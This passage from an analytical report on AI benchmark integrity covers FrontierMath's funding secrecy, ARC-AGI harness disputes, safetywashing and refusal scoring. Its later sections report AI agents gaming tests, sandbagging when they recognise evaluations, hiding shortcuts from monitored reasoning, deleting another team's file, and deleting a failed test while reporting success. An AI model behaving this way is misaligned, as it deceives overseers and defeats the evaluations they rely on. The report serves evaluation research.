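where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the leading models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how predictable the item has become to developers. The function φ is highest when difficulty and capability are equal. As models improve, easy items stop separating them, and the useful information shifts to the hardest items. SWE-bench Verified's history suggests an important exception. A task whose tests reject correct solutions looks exactly like a very hard task, so the items that outlast all the others may simply be broken. Designers should therefore recheck the remaining failures as scores rise, before treating them as the frontier.

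### Who controlled FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of original, unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to send problems by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper.

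In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, revealed that many of the mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark had not known about OpenAI's funding. An employee of Epoch AI, which developed it, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access to much of the data. The employee added that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train models on the problems.

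Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and their solutions, apart from a planned hold-out set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the problems. Epoch had always been allowed to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it had told only some of them.

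The hold-out set was to contain 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The employee described it on LessWrong as an existing safeguard, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Therefore, nobody outside OpenAI had verified the o3 score when OpenAI published it. The lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it ran its own test.

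OpenAI's ownership of the FrontierMath problems, its exclusive access and the delayed disclosure are on record, but there is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Several commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on them, by testing many experimental models on the problems and developing the ones that scored best. A promise not to train would not rule that out, and an outsider could hardly check for either.

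*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that the deal invalidates "the very idea of AI evaluation", though it concedes that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or impossible to prove. Secret, exclusive access is a good reason to distrust one company's score on one benchmark, but it doesn't invalidate results that Epoch obtained on problems OpenAI had never seen.

### Did access raise OpenAI's scores?

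Epoch AI has since compared how OpenAI's models perform on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on problems held out from it. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate mathematics, and Tier 4 is at research level. The figures come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch holds them out |
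|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant. That is weak reassurance for Tiers 1 to 3, because with only 53 held-out problems, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The data are compatible with a 20-point advantage or none. OpenAI can also read these 53 problems, though not their solutions. The Tier 4 hold-out is stricter because OpenAI can't see the problems, but they may be easier than the rest.

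Epoch could learn more by checking whether other companies' models show the same gaps. Those companies have no access to either group of problems, so any gaps in their models' scores would reflect a difference in difficulty or subject matter.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led FrontierMath in June 2026, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's exclusive access may still have given it some advantage, but not enough to keep it in first place.

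Those scores come from a second version of FrontierMath, in which Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the original problems. Correcting the errors raised scores for all models and left the rankings similar. Secrecy probably helped the errors go unnoticed for so long, because few outsiders could read the problems.

### Epoch's later rules

After the controversy, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsorship publicly. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI's page for the original version, discloses that xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes such results however the model performs.

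Newer benchmarks in the series have no secret solutions because they use unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which has a grant from Schmidt Sciences, began with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. A computer program checks each proposed solution. Epoch charges for access to these programs but commits to offering it uniformly and never exclusively. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another 68 problems, written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Each AI system has a fixed budget to prove or disprove them.

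The problems in Epoch's Open Problems benchmark are unsolved, so a sponsor can't get early access to the solutions. Epoch has to remove a problem once somebody solves it, because later models could look up the answer. Epoch acknowledges that the benchmark therefore can't provide a score for comparing models. It also includes only problems whose solutions a program can check, which may favour the kind of mathematics that AI does best.

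### ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles

The researcher François Chollet devised ARC-AGI to test whether a system can solve kinds of puzzle it has never seen. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, publishes some puzzles for practice and keeps two other sets hidden. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set over the internet, so the models' owners receive those puzzles. Contest entries run offline on the fully private set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, explains that the foundation reports leading scores only on the hidden sets, to reduce overfitting and contamination.

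The foundation also checked that people could solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Between two and ten members of the public tried each one, and at least two people solved it without training. This kind of check could have caught many of SWE-bench Verified's faults before release, because the tests would have rejected good solutions written by independent engineers.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, each contest entry can use only about $50 of computing for 120 puzzles. Winning entries are open source, and in 2026 ARC Prize added midway prizes for the best open solutions so that rivals could build on them. A contestant can still win with a trick that works only on these puzzles, but everyone will be able to see the trick.

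### What developers built for ARC-AGI

Training larger models on more data, the main method of the day, did little to raise scores on the first version of ARC-AGI. Scores rose once systems could reason or adapt during the test. ARC Prize (2025) credits the 2024 round with pinpointing the arrival of reasoning systems and the 2025 round with encouraging "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves its answer. This is the designer's own account. Companies wanted reasoning models for many other purposes, so ARC-AGI more likely detected their arrival than caused it.

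By March 2026, The Decoder described the first two versions of ARC-AGI as effectively saturated, largely because of software that developers had built around the models. Scores under the contest's cost limit rose later. The 2025 winner solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Leaked answers are very unlikely to explain the rise, because the entries ran offline on private puzzles.

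*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one contestant's system, which scored 87.22 on the contest's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several agents write and test small programs that might solve a puzzle, and another agent revises their answers. Much of the remaining work went into fitting an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters onto four modest chips, for example by storing parts of it in three bits per number. Frieder also used reinforcement learning on records of the system's own runs. Other developers can use the compression methods on any large model. The reinforcement learning is closer to training on the test task, and its value outside these puzzles is unknown.

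### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts agents into simple video games without telling them the rules or the goal. At first, every leading model scored below 1%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the official harness, the software that runs a model through the test. GPT-5.6's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

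By September, ARC Prize was using two harnesses. The standard one lets a model select which notes to carry forward, while the "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Test | Entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, 2025 | 24.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, 2026 | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Contest winner, 2026 | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
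| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Provider Adapter | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the 62.7% run at $26,000, so the commercial and contest scores were achieved on very different budgets. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% figure.

Customers can use the same two settings, so 99.9% fairly describes what OpenAI's product can do, and the gap between the two scores isn't evidence of cheating. The standard harness is better for comparing models under common conditions. Comparing one company's adapter score with another's standard score would mislead a buyer. OpenAI may have wanted to correct a measurement error, to look better, or both, and its public statements aren't enough to tell which.

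Hidden games prevent developers from memorising solutions, but developers can still build practice games of the same type. Outsiders can't tell how much this practice contributed to the rise in scores from below 1%.

### Paying to change the test

In the model of influence from *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a company's payoff is

R(s) − C(q, b) − κ(ℓ).

R(s) is the reward for score s. The company invests q in real quality and b in preparing for the benchmark, at cost C. It also spends effort ℓ on influencing the benchmark's design, at cost κ. This effort adds λℓa to an item's weight, where λ is how easily the design process can be influenced and a is how much the item favours the company.

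Suppose a model scores 80 in coding and 60 in mathematics, and the two count equally, for a total of 70. If the company that developed the model gets coding's weight raised to 60%, the total rises to 72, though the model hasn't changed. The company could achieve much the same by influencing which items the benchmark's designer includes or when the designer retires them.

FrontierMath fits this model best, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and owned its problems, but the fit is only partial. OpenAI is known to have obtained access, which makes preparation easier, but nobody has shown that it steered the choice of problems toward its models' strengths. The formulas don't cover the advantage of access, because they treat an item's exposure as the same for every company.

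OpenAI had more direct control over SWE-bench Verified, since it selected the tasks, announced the retirement and recommended the successor. Nothing suggests that it picked tasks to suit its own models. Its clearest attempt to change a test came in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, when it argued for conditions that raised its score. The foundation soon reported results under similar conditions. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI's criticism caused the change, and the change may have improved the test. OpenAI also made its argument in public, where other companies could answer it.

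### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would cover how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests enforce, and what the designer did to limit leakage. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also show a score for that part alone. He wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks, such as "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without disclosing anything about the test's contents.

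The second score could change a buyer's decision. Suppose model X passes 400 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, including 20 of the 82 faulty ones, and model Y passes 395, none of which are faulty. X leads by 80% to 79%. On the 418 tasks left after excluding the faulty ones, Y leads by 94.5% to 90.9%. Outsiders can't make this calculation for real models because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its overall findings without saying which tasks were faulty.

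An audit trail can also make a benchmark seem more reliable than it is. In August 2024, SWE-bench Verified's audit trail would have correctly shown that three experts had checked every task. The faults were discovered only when strong models kept failing the same tasks. The trail therefore has to include later audits, and those need funding.

Publishing every unstated requirement would tell developers exactly what the tests look for. Adding the requirements to the task instructions, where every model can read them, would be fairer. For hidden tests, *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends keeping current items secret while disclosing procedures, such as who wrote the items and how the designer checks for contamination. FrontierMath's history strongly supports also disclosing who paid for the benchmark, who owns the items and who can see them. If its contract had allowed it, Epoch could have published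 all of that in November 2024 without revealing any math problems.

Developers have little reason to adopt the proposal voluntarily, since an audit can only make a good score look worse. Leaderboard operators are better placed to insist on it. Terminal-Bench already requires a run record for every pass, and an operator could also refuse to list a benchmark whose designer won't disclose its funding, access rules and known faults. That would not cover the internal scores that companies publish in their own announcements, which buyers can only ignore.

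## Safety benchmarks: whether a better score means a safer model

Developers also publish scores on safety benchmarks, which test properties such as honesty, fairness and resistance to misuse. Designers of coding benchmarks want a better score to reflect greater general capability, but on a safety benchmark, greater capability may help a model answer the questions without making it less likely to do harm.

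### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, introduced a way to check for this. Their title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. The check has three steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark so that its scores have the same average and spread. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.
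2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted total on which the models differ most. This total is a model's capability score. Among 26 chat models, it captured 70.8% of the variation.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by safety score, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

With n models and no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's capability rank and its safety rank. Suppose five models, listed from most to least capable, come second, first, third, fifth and fourth on a safety benchmark. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 0.8, or 80%.

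The table shows some of the results. A higher safety score always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models behaved worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
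| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user favours | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues compare these figures with the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, which was 67.5%. A stricter comparison is the typical correlation between one capability benchmark and the combined score, which the 70.8% figure implies is about 84%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close to that, so they behave much like ordinary capability tests, though the evidence that Chatbot Arena does too is weaker.

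ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy test how it behaves. That distinction fits the results, but Ren and colleagues warn against relying on it without measuring whether a benchmark is distinct from capability, because plausible arguments about this had often been wrong.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. In a simplified version, a perfectly calibrated model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. An overconfident model that is always 99% sure but right 90% of the time gets a better score, about 0.10, because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a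 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, compared with only 20.1% for a measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that developers stop citing highly correlated benchmarks as evidence of safety work. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

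### Capability can make a model safer

A property can improve with capability and still matter for safety. For example, a more capable model is less likely to misread an instruction and delete the wrong files. Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems cause fewer random accidents, but add that such systems could do more harm if used maliciously. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how often it makes dangerous mistakes, even if the rate fell only because the model became more capable.

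The correlation between capability and safety scores helps evaluators judge whether a developer's safety work added anything beyond what a larger model would have achieved anyway. For a single model, an evaluator could predict the safety score from capability and compare it with the actual score. If models of similar capability average 70% on a safety test and one scores 76%, the extra 6 points are a better sign of safety work than the 76%.

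Even a high correlation does not prove that capability caused the safety scores, because companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues' results for base models, which have had no such training, partly address this concern. Among those models, TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with capability, and MT-Bench scores had a 64.2% correlation.

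The chat models also ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with common tuning, rankings agree more easily when models differ greatly in size, so the correlations might be much lower among today's leading models. Some recent results even show newer models behaving less safely. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

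### A model that refuses everything

Many safety benchmarks send a model harmful requests and count how often it helps. The security company Gray Swan runs tests of this kind for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results that it launched in December 2026. On requests for help with chemical weapons, a single attempt to get past the safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

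A model that refused every message would score 0% and take first place, although it would be useless. A developer could lower its model's score by making it refuse anything that mentions chemicals, but the model would then also refuse questions from students and people worried about cleaning products.

Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject prevents a model from scoring well by refusing both. For example, one request might ask which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed, so as to store them apart, and the other might ask how to use that gas on a neighbour. The table compares four models under two scoring rules. In the last column, a model gets credit only when it handles both requests in a pair correctly. These scores are calculated on the assumption that a model's mistakes on the two requests are independent.

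| Model's behaviour | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Tells most requests apart | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 85.5% |

Averaging the scores on harmful and harmless requests works only if the two groups count equally. If 90 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones were scored as a single total, a model that refused everything would score 90%. The harmful and harmless requests in each pair also need similar wording, or a model could pass by spotting suspicious words.

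Giving equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones may still be wrong for a certificate, because helping one person make a weapon is far worse than refusing one student's harmless request. A regulator could instead set a minimum refusal rate for harmful requests, then compare the models that meet it by how many harmless requests they answer.

A paired test also loses its protection when developers report only half of it. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, asks questions that a model can't answer from the information given, such as which of two people committed a crime. It also includes versions that supply the missing information, so a model that always answers "unknown" fails them. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on the answerable versions as a safety measure. Those versions mainly test reading comprehension, and scores on them had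 a 76.8% correlation with capability.

### When a low score is the good result

Some safety tests measure whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help build a weapon or evade its overseers. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, describes tests of whether a model can work out its own situation and reason about how to get around monitoring. If the model fails these tests, the developer can argue that it very likely couldn't carry out a deceptive plan in real use, and so is safe to release in that respect.

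Tests of dangerous abilities reverse the usual incentive. A developer competing on a coding benchmark will look for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out its model's best work. On a dangerous-ability test, the same developer may prefer a low score, and can get one by putting less effort into that search. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts at each task. With one attempt per task, it would score about 2%. With 100 independent attempts per task, it would succeed at least once on about 87% of tasks. Both scores are accurate, but only the higher one shows what a persistent criminal could do.

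Gaming is harder to spot on a test for dangerous abilities than on a capability benchmark, because a developer that makes too little effort to bring out those abilities leaves no leaked answers or suspicious files. An evaluator can set the minimum effort in advance, including the number of attempts, the tools and any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning every model on the same practice tasks could also reduce the advantage of not preparing a model for the test, but only if those tasks brought out the dangerous ability without teaching it.

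Another remedy is to pay outsiders to find attacks that succeed. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes, across 19 public contests, to people who try to break models' safeguards. It doesn't tell contestants which company's model they are attacking, so they have little reason to go easy on any company. In November 2026, the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least resistant.

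### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that tests will stay informative about real use only if their designers allow for models that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. They recommend using game theory to expose the assumptions behind claims that a model is safe.

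Suppose a model gains 1 unit from misconduct in real use but loses 9 units if it misbehaves in a test, perhaps because its developer then retrains it. If it assigns probability p to being tested, it will misbehave when 1 − p > 9p, or when p is below 10%. If tests and real work look identical, and the model estimates that at least a tenth of its tasks are tests, it will behave well everywhere. If it can tell them apart, it will behave well in every test and badly in real use. This resembles Lazear's example of speed traps, where drivers obey the limit everywhere only if they can't see the police.

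Recognition need not be perfect to distort a score. If a model misbehaves in a share m of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share r of tests, its measured rate of misconduct is

m × (1 − r).

With real misconduct (m) at 20% and test recognition (r) at 75%, the measured misconduct rate is 5%. That rate would fall to 2% if better training cut real misconduct to 8%, or if the model started to recognise 90% of tests and behaved as badly as before. A designer who sees only the measured rate can't tell which happened.

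Current models respond to such cues. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended causally on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether partial success would earn points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. A low rate of misconduct in tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety for this model than for one that rarely notices it is being tested, though this doesn't prove that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

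Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on models recognizing tests and deliberately underperforming, as part of its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### A penalty that changed what the model wrote

Evaluators often look for misconduct in a model's written reasoning, where the model may discuss a shortcut before taking it. This works only while the reasoning remains a fair guide to what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

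Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions, the change for every 100 initial shortcuts would be as follows.

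| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Counting suspicious words would have shown a large improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and hiding about four times as many. Google measured both these words and the behaviour they were supposed to reveal, whereas Goodhart's law is usually illustrated with anecdotes.

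Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was assigned without access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. It is less clear that the penalty caused the 26% rise, since models often learn more shortcuts as reinforcement learning continues. The first run was also small and was not used for any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

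Developers can optimise a model for a safety indicator without using an explicit penalty. *nostalgebraist's shortform* criticises a process in which a developer runs the same safety tests on many snapshots of a model during training and uses the results to steer training until most of the tests pass. Any model released this way will pass most of the tests, whether it is safe or has only learned to look safe. An unsafe snapshot can also pass by chance. If each unsafe snapshot has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. A developer could keep some tests out of this process and run them once, on the final model.

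### A public ranking of cheating

Gray Swan's tracker also ranks 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and filed no report.

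| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance.

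The cheating rate appears to measure something other than general capability. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on a different test, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 attacks succeeded against them only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, respectively. Yet the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, well behind OpenAI's best. A single common factor could not produce both rankings. A buyer therefore needs the result for the particular risk that concerns them, and a developer can choose which ranking to advertise.

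Gray Swan keeps its test items private, but developers can still practise on similar scenarios, as they can with ARC-AGI's hidden games. Gray Swan publishes results for every model and environment, but outsiders can't judge whether the line between cheating and initiative is drawn sensibly in each scenario. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers, who might learn from them what the scenarios in its public tests are like.

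### Good conduct and honesty

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. That competition will depend on what the ranking counts. Its headline figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, with no separate credit for reporting it. A model that cheats in 5% of runs and always reports it would rank below one that cheats in 3% and always conceals it, though many employers would prefer the first.

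Imperfect detection makes this worse. The AI Security Institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its AI monitor may miss some cases. A developer could therefore lower its model's published rate by making cheating rarer or by making it harder to notice. Google's accident shows that training can make cheating harder to notice without anyone intending it.

A scoring rule could make disclosing cheating a better choice than concealing it. Suppose reviewers catch 76% of concealed cheating, the rate at which Shao and colleagues' judge caught copied solutions. If the penalty for each detected case is 1 point, a model that conceals its cheating loses 0.76 points per case on average. The penalty for a disclosed case should then be less than 0.76 points, say 0.5. If it were also a full point, the model would lose fewer points on average by concealing. The penalty for disclosed cheating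 can't be zero, or a model could cheat and confess every time without losing points.

### Conduct outside the test scenarios

A ranking based on small workplace tasks is useful only if conduct on them predicts conduct elsewhere. Its defenders argue that cheating when little is at stake points to larger problems when more is, a claim Cawley (2026) makes in the title of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports an experiment that supports this claim. After a model was trained to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm, its rate of successful cheating on tasks involving serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the result is weaker evidence about how a model would behave on very different tasks.

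The experiment also did not test whether training a model not to cheat on small tasks reduces serious misconduct. This is the more important question, because a developer that wants a better rank will train its model that way. The model might learn a general rule against cheating, or it might learn what test scenarios look like.

Seeing a teammate cheat can also lead a well-behaved agent to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. On a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a teammate's cheating accepted, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

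Rejecting bad work gave limited protection, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A cheating rate measured on single agents could therefore be far too low for companies that run agents in teams. Benchmark designers could add scenarios in which the record already contains a teammate's shortcut.

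Records of real work provide a check on benchmark results that doesn't depend on invented scenarios. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions for the research group Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of overselling success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted all the tests.

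These rates can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's, because real sessions contain fewer temptations than scenarios built to offer them. But an evaluator could rank the models by each rate and compare the two orders. If the models that rarely cheat on the tracker also mislead users least in real sessions of similar difficulty, developers who train for a better rank are probably making their models more trustworthy. If the two orders diverge as companies begin to compete on the tracker, the companies are probably training for its scenarios.
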